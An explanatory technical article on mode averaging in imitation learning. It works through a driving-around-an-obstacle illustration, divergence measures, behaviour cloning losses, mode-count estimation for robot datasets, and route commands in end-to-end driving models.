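# Mode averaging when one reward or policy is fitted to demonstrations of several strategies

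## What mode averaging is and what causes it

Mode averaging is a failure of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that builds behaviour from recordings of experts. It can happen when one model is fitted to recordings of experts who do the same task in different ways. The model then produces a blend that no expert showed. In the usual example, some drivers steer left around an obstacle, others steer right, and the model steers between them, into the obstacle. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racecar driver in this position. The failure also occurs on real robots. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reports a test with 100 demonstrations of pushing an object past an obstacle, half to the left and half to the right. The controller trained by ordinary regression pushed the object straight ahead.

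A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions an expert took in them. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state. A reward is a number that scores states and actions by how well they serve the task, and demonstrations do not include it. Behaviour cloning (BC) uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action from the state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy to maximize it. Adversarial imitation trains a policy to fool a classifier that separates its behaviour from the experts'. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

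The driver's problem reduces to one number, the lateral position at which the car passes the obstacle. Suppose, with invented figures, that the obstacle covers positions from −0.5 to 0.5. Half the demonstrations are normally distributed around −1 and half around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The nearer edge of the obstacle is then five standard deviations from the centre of each group, so only about 3 demonstrations in 10 million would touch it. But the average of all the demonstrations is 0, the centre of the obstacle.

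Each group is a mode: one of several well-separated clusters of valid actions or trajectories in the same situation. The last four words matter. A driver who turns left at one junction and right at another shows variety, but the junction settles the action and a model can learn both turns without conflict. The trouble comes from conditional multimodality, meaning several modes for the same observation. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, define it by requiring that the experts' actions for an observation fall into finitely many sets, with a positive distance between any two of them. In the illustration, the intervals from −1.4 to −0.6 and from 0.6 to 1.4 come close to meeting this. They hold all but about 6 in 100,000 demonstrations and leave a gap of 1.2. (A normal curve never quite reaches zero, so a strict reader would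 have to cut off the tails.)

### Where several modes come from

Three quite different histories could lie behind the same two clusters.

One driver may not care which side to pass on, because both earn the same reward. The same person may then pass on the left today and on the right tomorrow. Ke and colleagues describe an expert like this, who has no clear preference between several near-optimal solutions.

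Drivers may also share an aim but differ in habit. *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024), a paper on robot policies that predict several actions at a time, represents habits as hidden variables, such as a demonstrator's handedness or current subgoal. These can persist over many time steps and vary considerably between demonstrations. A left-handed demonstrator stays left-handed for the whole run, so the early part of the run gives information about the rest, but a policy that receives only the current state doesn't have that information.

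The drivers may also want different things. Suppose those who pass on the left want to leave room for cyclists, while those who pass on the right want the shorter line. Each group would rank the other's route below its own. A single reward that scores both sides equally could reproduce the pooled data, but it would not describe either group's preferences. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes between variety that comes from pursuing different goals and variety from taking different paths to one goal.

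Lateral positions alone are not enough to distinguish these histories, or to rule out a similar case in which the expert had a reason that the recorded observation omits. For example, in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a planner with access to the whole map of a 5 m × 5 m workspace generated about 10,000 trajectories, and the policy has to imitate them from a 3 m × 3 m window around the robot. Some choices that look arbitrary from inside the window may have had a good reason outside it. A better observation could remove this ambiguity, but it would not do so for a driver who really is indifferent.

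### Three measures of mismatch

Fitting a model means making its behaviour close to the experts', and the result depends on how closeness is measured. Here *p* is the experts' distribution and *q* is the learner's. In the illustration, both are distributions over lateral positions, but in general they can be over actions in a given state, state-action pairs or whole trajectories.

The forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, or forward KL, is

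$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx .$$

The forward KL divergence averages over what the experts did and penalises the learner for giving low probability to any of it. If the learner gives zero probability to something the experts did with positive probability, the divergence is infinite. As Ke and colleagues point out, it has no explicit penalty for behaviour the experts never showed. It penalises such behaviour only indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and any probability the learner gives to paths through the obstacle leaves less for the two routes.

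The reverse KL swaps the roles:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx .$$

The average is now over the learner's behaviour, and the penalty is for behaviour that the experts did not show. A learner that always passes on the left receives only a small penalty for never passing on the right.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

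$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

It is symmetric and can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 with natural logarithms. It penalises omission and invention alike, and neither without limit. Ke and colleagues argue that it can therefore lead to either averaging or collapse, depending on the task, the demonstrations and the starting point of the optimisation. (The formula in their paper is twice the usual one, which changes the value but not the location of the minimum.)

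Imitation learning methods differ in which of these measures they minimise. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) put several methods into a common form in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. In that form, BC minimises the forward KL between action distributions, averaged over the states that the expert visited. GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between distributions of state-action pairs, with an added bonus for randomness in the policy. IRL methods differ in the direction of the KL they minimise. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, place the maximum-entropy form of IRL under the forward KL, while AIRL, a later adversarial descendant, minimises the reverse KL.

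### Why a fit averages

People often call the forward KL "mode-averaging", as if the loss did the damage alone. It doesn't. All three divergences are zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so, as Arenz and Neumann note, they share the same optimum whenever the learner can match the experts exactly. For the forward KL a short calculation shows what this means for BC. The divergence splits into two terms,

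$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-H(p)-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log q(x)],$$

where *H*(*p*), the entropy of the experts' distribution, does not depend on the learner. Minimising the forward KL is therefore the same as maximising the average log-probability of the demonstrations, which is what BC does when it fits a probability distribution by maximum likelihood. Given unlimited data and a model that can represent two humps, the best fit to the driving data is the expert mixture itself: half the probability near −1, half near +1, and 3 parts in 10 million inside the obstacle.

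Mode averaging also requires a model too restricted to represent the mixture. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) explains that when the target has several modes and the model has only one, minimising the forward KL makes the model cover all of them, even if that means putting high probability where the target has almost none. This is why a single Gaussian fitted to the driving data centres on the obstacle. Fitting the same Gaussian with the reverse KL instead moves it to one side of the road, though not necessarily the better side, since the optimisation can get stuck in a local optimum.

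With squared error, the restriction is implicit in the loss. A policy trained this way returns one position *x*, and in the illustration its expected squared error is *x*² + 1.01. The loss is 1.01 for crashing into the middle of the obstacle, about half the 2.01 for taking either of the experts' routes. A bigger network does not help, because the average of the demonstrated actions minimizes the loss whatever the network's size. A "flexible" policy here has to be one whose output distribution can take different shapes, and adding parameters alone does not provide that.

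*EBGAN-MDN* (Li, Barth and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect on a toy problem, a hyperbola on which every input has two correct outputs. A network trained with squared error captured an average of 0.032 modes out of two, while a mixture density network, whose output is a weighted sum of Gaussians, captured 1.988.

A restricted policy does not always average, because the restriction applies to each decision and a long trajectory contains many decisions. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a policy with a single Gaussian at every step is run 128 times from the same starting point, and some runs pass on each side of an obstacle. Small random displacements accumulate, and once a run has drifted to one side, it is in a new state, for which the policy has a different Gaussian. The driver in the illustration makes only one decision, so displacements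 cannot accumulate in this way.

Flexible models do not always reproduce the mixture of strategies in the demonstrations. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action through a series of denoising steps and can in principle represent very complicated distributions. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that when ordinary diffusion policies were trained on demonstrations balanced across strategies, one strategy accounted for 97.6% of runs in Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target. In a shoe-placing task with four demonstrated strategies, the shares were 37.8%, 37.8%, 24.4% and zero. The paper proposes a remedy, which creates an incentive to show the imbalance, but the imbalance appeared in all seven of its tasks.

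Datres and colleagues give one reason why a flexible model can still fail. A sampler that maps noise to actions smoothly cannot give substantial probability to many well-separated modes. To cover them, it must either change very sharply between neighbouring noise values or produce some samples that fall between the modes. Changing the divergence may not solve the problem either. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) says that expressive models may reduce the difference between forward and reverse KL, but still expects the two objectives to perform differently in practice.

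### Averaging, collapse and stitching

An observer could tell most of these outcomes apart by watching the cars. If the policy averages, cars drive where no expert drove, and in this example they hit the obstacle. Mode collapse looks like competent driving because every car gets past the obstacle, always on the left. Detecting it requires counting the routes taken over many runs and comparing them with the demonstrations, which also include the right-hand route.

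The choice of metric also affects whether two models can be told apart. Li and colleagues also tested an adversarial model without the mixture output, and it settled on one branch of the hyperbola. This model and the squared-error network both scored exactly zero on how often a model captures both modes, but the adversarial model captured 0.990 modes on average and the squared-error network captured 0.032.

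Stitching joins parts of different experts' trajectories into a sequence that no expert produced, such as passing left of one obstacle and right of the next when every expert kept to one side throughout. It is harder to see than averaging because each part comes from a real demonstration. Stitching can also happen in front of a single obstacle. Peng and colleagues note that a sampled action is not tied to a route, so successive predictions can switch between routes. A car that swerves left, then right, then left again may end up in the middle and crash, just as it would under an averaging policy. The steering log distinguishes the two failures, since stitching produces a series of moves that experts made, while averaging produces a steady course that none of them chose.

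*Diffusion Policy* (2023) shows some of these behaviours at one state of a block-pushing task, where the robot can go left or right. The diffusion policy learned both routes and committed to one in each run. A recurrent network with a Gaussian-mixture output favoured one side. Behavior Transformer, a model that chooses among clusters of actions, failed to commit to either. The diffusion policy's result is hard to reconcile with the 97.6% in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, which deserves more weight as a measure of diversity because it counts whole runs.

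Stitching is often the goal in offline reinforcement learning, which trains on fixed data that include rewards. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately builds it in, and the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a way to get a policy better than any single demonstrated trajectory. Those methods can use the reward to judge whether a join is good, a check that plain imitation lacks. Even in plain imitation, the damage depends on the task. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that human demonstrators' actions depend on more than the current observation, and also that policies on Libero, a standard set of manipulation tasks, do well without consistency from step to step. One possible reason is that such benchmarks contain few situations where the demonstrations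 split between distinct actions. Datres and colleagues found limited conditional multimodality in the standard robotic simulations they analysed.

### When one strategy is enough

Ke and colleagues regard collapse as the outcome to aim for in many tasks. A car that always passes on the left arrives safely, and its path resembles ones already on record, so its behaviour is predictable. If the experts were indifferent, or differed only in habit, little is lost, but collapse still removes alternatives. Datres and colleagues describe a robot arm that can reach the same point with quite different joint angles. If the arm keeps only one solution, it has no alternative when an obstacle or a joint limit blocks that solution.

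The argument fails when the strategies express different people's aims. In the cyclist example, a policy that always takes the shorter line ignores what half the drivers cared about, and this can't be detected from collision counts or success rates. According to Ke and colleagues, which half is ignored depends on the mix of modes in the data and on how the optimisation is initialised, so with an even split it depends on the initialisation.

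Position 0, the average, gives neither group what it wanted, so it is not a compromise between them. A policy that copied the mixture perfectly would still leave room for cyclists on a random half of its trips, regardless of who is in the car. To serve a particular passenger, the policy must be told whose aim applies.

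## Checking whether the demonstrations contain several modes

Demonstrations are rarely labeled with the expert's strategy, so anyone fitting a policy first has to estimate at which states the experts split, and into how many groups. Plain regression is safe if they never split, but otherwise the easiest fix may be to record the reason for the split.

### What counts as a mode

The definition by Datres and colleagues, finitely many sets of actions with gaps between them, applies to one state *s* at a time. The sets $C_k(s)$ are the modes, *K*(*s*) is their number, and their separation Δ(*s*) is the smallest distance between any two:

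$$\Delta(s)=\min_{k\neq k'}\operatorname{dist}\big(C_k(s),\,C_{k'}(s)\big)>0 .$$

For the driver at the obstacle, *K*(*s*) = 2 and Δ(*s*) = 1.2.

Entropy reflects both the number of modes and how evenly the experts divide among them. It is $-\sum_k m_k\log_2 m_k$, where $m_k$ is the share of experts in mode *k*. An even split between two modes has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits, and sixteen equally common modes have 4 bits.

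The definition does not determine *K*(*s*). A single set containing every action satisfies it, because there is no second set to measure a distance to. With a finite dataset, an analyst could also put each recorded action in its own set. The analyst therefore has to choose a scale, and the task is probably the best guide. For example, the two sets at the obstacle need to be separate because the positions between them cause a crash.

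In practice analysts often count peaks in the density of the actions, and two groups of experts do not always produce two peaks. Take an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −*d* and +*d* and the same standard deviation σ. Its slope is zero wherever

$$x=d\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{d\,x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The midpoint *x* = 0 always solves this equation. Two other solutions, the peaks, exist only if *d* is greater than σ, so the mixture has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart. Up to that distance, the density is highest at the midpoint, and a policy that returns the average does what the experts often did. Even at three standard deviations, the density at the midpoint is 64% of its value at the peaks, a dip that could easily be missed in a small dataset. The two groups of drivers in the illustration are 20 standard deviations apart.

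### Estimating the number of modes

When observations are continuous, hardly any state occurs twice, so the data contain only one action for each history, and evidence of other choices has to come from similar states in other demonstrations. But if an analyst pools similar states and clusters the actions directly, one mode can look like two. For example, a driver slightly left of the lane centre steers right and a driver slightly right of it steers left, though both are just keeping to the lane.

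The estimator of Datres and colleagues corrects for this. Its steps, for each state under examination, are:

1. Find the most similar state in every other demonstration of the same task. Keep it if its coordinates differ from those of the examined state by at most half a standard deviation (as a root-mean-square average).
2. Take the next *H* actions after each of the states kept. Compress each sequence to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the sequences vary most.
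3. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the states and the compressed sequences together. Choose the number of Gaussians with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters.
4. Compute from this mixture the distribution of action sequences at exactly the examined state. This removes differences that arise only because the neighbours were in slightly different states.
5. Draw 4,096 samples from that distribution and move each one uphill to a peak. Count the peaks that collect at least 2.5% of the samples, and compute the entropy of their shares.

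Counting peaks instead of Gaussians avoids overcounting, because two overlapping Gaussians often describe a single lopsided hump. But step 5 doesn't check for a gap between the peaks, so the estimate can be 2 when the formal definition gives only one mode.

The estimator was nearly exact on four synthetic navigation tasks with known answers. The tasks have 2, 4, 16 and 16 modes, and the estimates averaged 2.000, 4.000, 15.970 and 15.920. The estimated entropies were within 0.04 bits of the correct values. Conditions were favourable, because each task had 1,000 demonstrations and the test examined only starting states. The validation therefore tests the clustering better than it tests the search for similar states, and that search is probably the harder part on a real robot.

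Estimates for robot datasets were much lower, as these averages over the examined states show:

| Dataset | Modes, 10 actions | Entropy (bits), 10 actions | Modes, 30 actions | Entropy (bits), 30 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.068 | 0.038 | 1.005 | 0.004 |
| LIBERO | 1.014 | 0.007 | 1.027 | 0.017 |
| Meta-World | 1.037 | 0.020 | 1.067 | 0.043 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.136 | 0.082 | 1.164 | 0.103 |
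| Kitchen | 1.143 | 0.083 | 1.231 | 0.147 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.468 | 0.432 | 2.267 | 0.760 |

Meta-World is a suite of 50 simulated manipulation tasks. In UR3 BlockPush a robot arm pushes two blocks to two targets in either order, and in Kitchen an arm completes a series of household subtasks. Tissue grasping is the only one of the six that uses a real robot. A surgical instrument has to grasp a segment of model bowel on one side or the other of a region it must not touch, and the 90 demonstrations divide evenly between the two sides.

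Datres and colleagues call the low figures surprising, because researchers have used several of these benchmarks to evaluate policies built for multimodal data. But an average over states can be low even when the few states with two modes are enough to make a policy fail. If no state has more than two modes, an average of 1.14 means that about one state in seven has two. If drivers commit to a side of an obstacle within the first five steps of a 100-step demonstration, the average is 1.05, between the two Push-T estimates, and a regression policy could still hit the obstacle every time. On tissue grasping, regression failed in every trial with 10-action sequences, for which the average was only 1.47. A list of the states with more than one estimated mode, with the recordings that pass through them, would be more useful than the average.

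The estimate also depends on the search radius, because a small radius leaves few neighbours and a large one mixes different situations. For Kitchen with 30 actions, the estimate was 1.000, 1.231 and 1.145 at radii of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. None of the simulated datasets exceeded 1.24 at any of these radii, so the general finding holds at all three.

Rare strategies are harder to rule out. If 5% of experts use a strategy and a state has 20 neighbours, there is a 36% chance that none of the neighbours shows it. The 2.5% cutoff also discards the rarest strategies that do appear in the data, which could include an emergency manoeuvre.

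### Sequence length and observation

Two strategies often begin with nearly the same action. Suppose the cars start on the centre line 20 steps before the obstacle, and each group drifts 0.05 to its own side per step while its standard deviation stays at 0.1. After two steps the group means are 0.2 apart, exactly two standard deviations, and the cars' positions still form a single peak. After three steps there are two peaks. An analyst who checked only the positions after two steps would conclude that all the drivers use the same strategy.

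Longer sequences can also contain more decisions. If there are two obstacles in a row and two ways around each, sequences that end after the first obstacle form two modes, and sequences that cover both form four. It is sensible to examine sequences of the length that the policy will predict, and Datres and colleagues chose their horizons with this in mind. Their robot policies predicted 10 actions and executed two before predicting again.

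Changing the horizon also changes which states the average includes. Each state examined must have *H* recorded actions after it, so a horizon of 30 leaves out the end of each demonstration, when the robot has usually settled on a side. This may account for part of the rise from 1.47 to 2.27 on tissue grasping. An average above 2 also means that the estimator found three or more modes at some states, although the task has two safe grasps. The estimated entropy is 0.76 bits, below the 1 bit of an even split, so the estimated mode count is too high and the entropy too low.

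*K*(*s*) depends just as much on what *s* includes. On LIBERO and Meta-World, the estimator compared only demonstrations with the same language instruction, so the low figures apply to a policy that receives the instruction. Without the instruction, an arm in its starting pose could be about to do any of several tasks.

The estimator also matches states by proprioception, meaning the robot's measurements of its own position, not by camera images. Two scenes with the arm in the same pose but a cup in different places would count as similar, so the estimator would count the different reaches as two modes even though a policy with a camera could tell the scenes apart. If the matching uses something the policy can't observe, the estimator can make the reverse error and miss modes. Datres and colleagues leave datasets with only visual features to future work.

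### When regression is good enough

If nearly every state has one mode, the average of the experts' actions resembles an expert's action, and squared error does no harm. Datres and colleagues compared a regression policy with six policies that can represent several modes and concluded that regression "remains competitive" on the simulated benchmarks. That summary is fair, though the results vary by benchmark. At the end of training, regression came first of the seven on UR3 BlockPush, with 1.99 of 2 goals reached. It came fifth on LIBERO (93.6%, against 92.3% to 97.1% for the others), sixth on Meta-World (57.7%), and last on Kitchen with camera images.

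These rankings don't follow the estimated number of modes. Regression ranked first on UR3 BlockPush, which has more estimated modes than LIBERO or Meta-World. The policy that did worst on Meta-World, at 34.1%, uses flow matching (a relative of diffusion) and can represent several modes. Something other than multimodality must explain much of the difference in performance between policies. Datres and colleagues cite concurrent work that attributes the advantage of flow-based policies on common benchmarks mainly to their iterative computation and the noise added in training.

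A policy fitted by regression may also succeed in states where the experts do split, if small deviations move the robot towards one branch, as they did for the single-Gaussian policy that could pass an obstacle on either side. Frequent replanning can then keep the robot there.

Varied behaviour is poor evidence of conditional multimodality. On UR3 BlockPush, the order of pushing in the regression policy's completed runs had an entropy of 0.98 bits, close to the 1 bit that an even split between two orders would give. A regression policy returns one output for each state, so the variety must have come from differences in the starting positions of the blocks and arm.

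### Recording the variable that explains the choice

Suppose someone had recorded which side each driver meant to take. For the drivers who chose the left, the expected squared error of a position *x* is (*x* + 1)² + 0.01. This is smallest at *x* = −1, the middle of the left-hand route, and the minimum is 0.01, compared with 1.01 when the side is not recorded. Adding the side as an input is enough for the same regression to avoid the obstacle it previously steered into.

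How much a recorded variable *C* helps depends on what it adds to the observation *S*. If *M* is the mode, then

$$H(M\mid S,C)=H(M\mid S)-I(M;C\mid S),$$

where the last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much *C* reveals about the mode to someone who already has the observation. In the illustration it is the full 1 bit. The driver's eye colour would contribute nothing.

*End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to junctions, where a camera image cannot show which way the driver intends to go. It treats the expert's action as a function of the observation and a hidden internal state, which includes the destination. A simple command can replace the full state if it captures the part that explains the choice. The demonstrators pressed a button when the intended turn became clear. The commands were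 to continue along the road, or to turn left, go straight or turn right at the next intersection. After training, a passenger or a route planner supplies the command. The loss was squared error on steering and acceleration, so the models had no special means of representing several modes.

Codevilla and colleagues tested two designs. In one, the network receives the command alongside the image and the car's speed. Nothing forces the network to use it, so they also built a branched network, in which all commands share the image processing but each has its own output module, and the command selects the module. They trained both on two hours of human driving in one simulated town and tested them there and in a second town, on 50 routes of at least 1 km each:

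| Policy | Success, training town | Success, new town | Km per infraction, training town |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% | 5.76 |
| Direction to the goal | 24% | 30% | 1.87 |
| Command as an input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 |
| One branch per command | 88% | 64% | 2.34 |

(The paper's text gives 24% instead of 26% for the policy without commands.) On a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area, the branched network missed none of the turns, while the network that took the command as an input missed 11.1%.

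The jump from 20% to 88% doesn't measure mode averaging, because a policy that doesn't know the destination would rarely reach it even if it took every turn perfectly. The policy without commands drove further between infractions in the training town than any other policy in the table, which Codevilla and colleagues attribute to its taking the simpler route at each intersection. That looks more like collapse than averaging. They also quote Dean Pomerleau, who reported in the early days of neural-network driving that his network could output two widely different directions at a fork and oscillate between them.

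The goal-direction result shows that recording an informative variable isn't always enough. An exact vector to the destination carries a lot of information about the route, but it barely helped because the simple network didn't learn to convert it into a sequence of turns. The network eventually left the road on a shortcut. For the drivers who disagree about cyclists, recording the side would prevent the crash, but only recording each driver's aim would let a passenger ask for more room for cyclists at the next junction.

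### Route commands in recent driving policies

The basic scheme is still in use. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a miniature car whose operator selects one of three commands on a direction pad. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how larger models take the command in different ways. UniAD converts it to a learned vector, which it uses as an additional input. TransFuser joins it to measurements of the car's own motion. VAD resembles the branched design in that it produces a trajectory for every command and selects the matching one.

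However, many of these models respond weakly to the command or not at all. Hua and colleagues removed or corrupted the commands given to TransFuser and found little effect on its score on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Removing the commands entirely improved the score. *Latent-Centroid Steering* (2026) describes models that are told to go straight but follow a visually prominent turning lane, and treats this as a form of collapse in policies trained by regression.

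The command labels are part of the problem. Real-world driving datasets usually have no commands entered by button press. Hua and colleagues explain that the makers of these datasets infer the command afterwards from the trajectory, using a fixed time or distance, and that this can produce misleading labels. One car that went straight on through a roundabout was labelled "turn left" because it had moved so far sideways. Another changed lanes to prepare for a distant turn while its label was "go forward", so the command did not explain the lane change.

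A correct label can still be redundant if the model's other inputs already show which way the car will go. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined a model called WA-JEPA in *LaWanle*, a benchmark of turns in simulators reconstructed from real drives. Swapping the model's command from left to right at a T-junction moved the end of its planned path by less than one degree, while the same swap turned UniAD's plan by about 80 degrees. In WA-JEPA's training data, the command named the correct side for 97% of turns, but 78% of turns were already visible in the car's past motion, and most of the rest could be predicted from the images. When the researchers set the command to "straight" on 300 recorded test turns, the model still planned the turn in 279. In terms of the formula above, *I*(*M*; *C* | *S*) was close to zero in the training data, so the model could fit the data well without using the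 command. As a result, it has not learned to use the command at junctions where the road also goes straight on and the command is needed.

In a second model, DrivoR, the command determines the plan only at low speed. Human drivers generally slow down before turning, so speed is another cue for a turn. When Gao and colleagues gave DrivoR a false speed of 2 m/s on 110 turns it had missed, it made 63 of them.

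The commands that matter most can also be rare. In a sample of 3,225 training examples from *SafeDriveVLA* (2026), 77% had the command to follow the road and fewer than 1% had the command to change lanes to the left. Codevilla and colleagues had avoided such an imbalance by putting equal numbers of examples for each command in every training batch.

Route input helps a model a lot when the model uses it. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a model called garage passed 51.3% of turns in one simulator with its route input and 22.7% without it. Removing the input also raised the share of turns it did not take from 3% to 39%.

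In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) tried to make the command informative again. Standard datasets pair each scene only with the command that the driver carried out, so a model is never trained on the same junction with a different command. They collected 14,918 intersection scenes and paired each with every other feasible command as well. No expert had driven these alternatives, so for models that learn by imitation they used the best-scoring of 4,096 candidate trajectories as the demonstration. With the added data, TransFuser followed 81.5% of commands, up from 67.5%, but its driving score on these scenes fell from 83.4 to 72.6. Wu and colleagues' own model, which is also trained on an explicit score for following the route, followed 87.6%, up from 73.9%, and its driving score fell less, from 91.4 to 88.0.

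## Fitting a policy by behaviour cloning

If nobody recorded why the experts chose different strategies, behaviour cloning has to fit one policy to all their demonstrations. The resulting policy depends mostly on the loss and the form of the policy's output, both of which engineers often choose by default.

### Squared error returns the mean

Let *a* be an expert's action in state *s*, let *f* be the single action that the policy returns there, and let *m* be the average of the experts' actions in that state. Write *a* − *f* as (*a* − *m*) + (*m* − *f*), square it, and average over the experts:

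$$\mathbb{E}[(a-f)^2\mid s]=\mathbb{E}[(a-m)^2\mid s]+2(m-f)\,\mathbb{E}[a-m\mid s]+(m-f)^2 .$$

The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term is the variance of the experts' actions. Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is smallest when *f* = *m*. In the driving illustration, the variance is the 1.01 that remains at the best position, 0.

*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) derives this result for neural networks and points out that a least-squares fit recovers only the mean and the average squared deviation from it. A Gaussian and any other distribution that share those two values therefore give the same fit. For example, a single group of drivers whose positions are centred on the middle of the road, with a standard deviation of 1.005, would produce the same policy as two groups who both avoid the middle.

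Bishop studied inverse problems, in which each cause has one effect but an effect can have several possible causes. He generated 1,000 points from *x* = *t* + 0.3 sin(2π*t*) plus a little noise. A network with five hidden units learned to predict *x* from *t* very well. He then swapped the variables, so that the task was to predict *t* from *x*. A value of *x* near the middle of the range can come from three different values of *t*, and a network with 20 hidden units fitted the same points badly even after careful tuning.

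His second example is a robot arm with two links, of lengths 0.8 and 0.2. The network receives a target position for the hand and predicts the two joint angles. Many positions can be reached with the elbow either up or down, and these two solutions bend the elbow by the same amount in opposite directions. Averaging them cancels the bend, so the network straightens the arm and the hand overshoots. For example, if the correct bend is 60 degrees, the target is 0.917 from the base, but the straight arm reaches 1.0.

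Bishop tried least-squares networks with 5 to 30 hidden units, and they all performed about equally. The best had a root-mean-square positioning error of 0.0578 on 1,000 test points, while a network that could represent both solutions had an error of 0.0053. The least-squares network was worst where two solutions existed, but its errors were also large where there was only one. The derivation above treats each state separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every state, which may explain the errors where there was only one solution. Bishop suggests that a similar effect in his first example arose because the network had to make one global fit to all the data. Averaging at a fork could therefore also make the driving worse on the road before it.

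### A Gaussian policy also gets the spread wrong

Many policies output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and draw the action from the corresponding Gaussian. Fitting them by maximum likelihood means minimising the average negative log-likelihood,

$$L(\mu,\sigma)=\log\sigma+\tfrac12\log 2\pi+\frac{\mathbb{E}[(a-\mu)^2]}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The mean μ appears only in the last term, as a squared error, so its best value is again the average of the experts' actions. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives

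$$\frac1\sigma-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(a-\mu)^2]}{\sigma^3}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma^2=\mathbb{E}[(a-\mu)^2].$$

In the driving illustration, the spread within each group contributes 0.01 to this variance, and the distance of each group's mean from the overall mean contributes 1. The fitted standard deviation is therefore √1.01, or about 1.005, which is about ten times the standard deviation of either group.

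A policy that always takes the mean always crashes, while one that samples from the Gaussian crashes about 38% of the time. Another 39% of its runs fall in the bands the experts used, from 0.6 to 1.4 on either side. About 7% pass between those bands and the obstacle, and 16% swerve wider than nearly all the experts did.

This wide, badly placed Gaussian has a much higher likelihood than a narrow one on a valid route. A policy with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 would drive like an expert, but it would assign almost no probability to the actions of the drivers on the left. Its average log-likelihood would be about −99, compared with −1.42 for the wide Gaussian.

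An uneven split can hide the problem. If a share *w* of the drivers pass on the right, the mean is 2*w* − 1 and the variance is 0.01 + 4*w*(1 − *w*). The mean falls outside the obstacle once more than three-quarters of the drivers pass on the same side. With an 80/20 split it is 0.6, which clears the edge by 0.1. A deterministic policy that outputs this mean would pass every collision test, although only about 1 in 30,000 of the right-hand drivers came that close to the obstacle. Sampling from the fitted policy would still crash in about 36% of runs, because the standard deviation is 0.806.

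Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022), in *ABC*, measured how pooling demonstrations affects Gaussian policies. In their simplest test, the demonstrations clustered around −1 and 1, and the cloned policy chose −0.07. That action earns almost no reward, while the centre of either cluster earns 0.98. They then had a simulated agent travel from the bottom left corner of a square to either the top left or the bottom right, with 1,000 demonstrations of each. Entering a black square in the middle ended the run. Behaviour cloning earned an average reward of 758 when they trained it on the first target alone and 779 on the second, slightly more than the demonstrations. When they trained it on both sets together, it earned 0.22. The pooled data contained all the demonstrations from the two separate sets, so a shortage of examples can't explain the failure.

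### Absolute error returns the median

Some engineers replace squared error with absolute error, which is less sensitive to outliers. Increasing the policy's action *x* slightly moves it away from every expert action below it and towards every one above it, so

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}|a-x|=P(a<x)-P(a>x).$$

The loss stops falling when half the experts are on each side, which is the definition of the median. When one group is larger, the median lies within that group. This table compares the fits for the driving illustration:

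| Share passing right | Mean | Fitted standard deviation | Crashes when sampling the Gaussian | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 1.005 | 38% | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.985 | 38% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.806 | 36% | 0.97 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.447 | 18% | 0.99 |

At 60% the median already follows an ordinary right-hand route, while the mean still hits the obstacle. The drawback is mode collapse, because the median policy never passes on the left.

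An even split between the two routes leaves the median almost undetermined. The expected absolute error is about 1.00 anywhere in the gap between the groups, and 1.04 at the centre of either route, so minimising it could place the policy almost anywhere in the gap, most of which is obstacle. A 51/49 split is not much safer. The slope of the loss across the gap is only 0.02, and in a sample of 100 demonstrations there is an almost 40% chance that most follow the less common route.

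The median is also guaranteed to match the most common strategy only when more than half of the demonstrations use it. If 40% of drivers take a left-hand route, 20% go through a gap in the middle and 40% take a right-hand route, the median is the middle route, which is the least common of the three.

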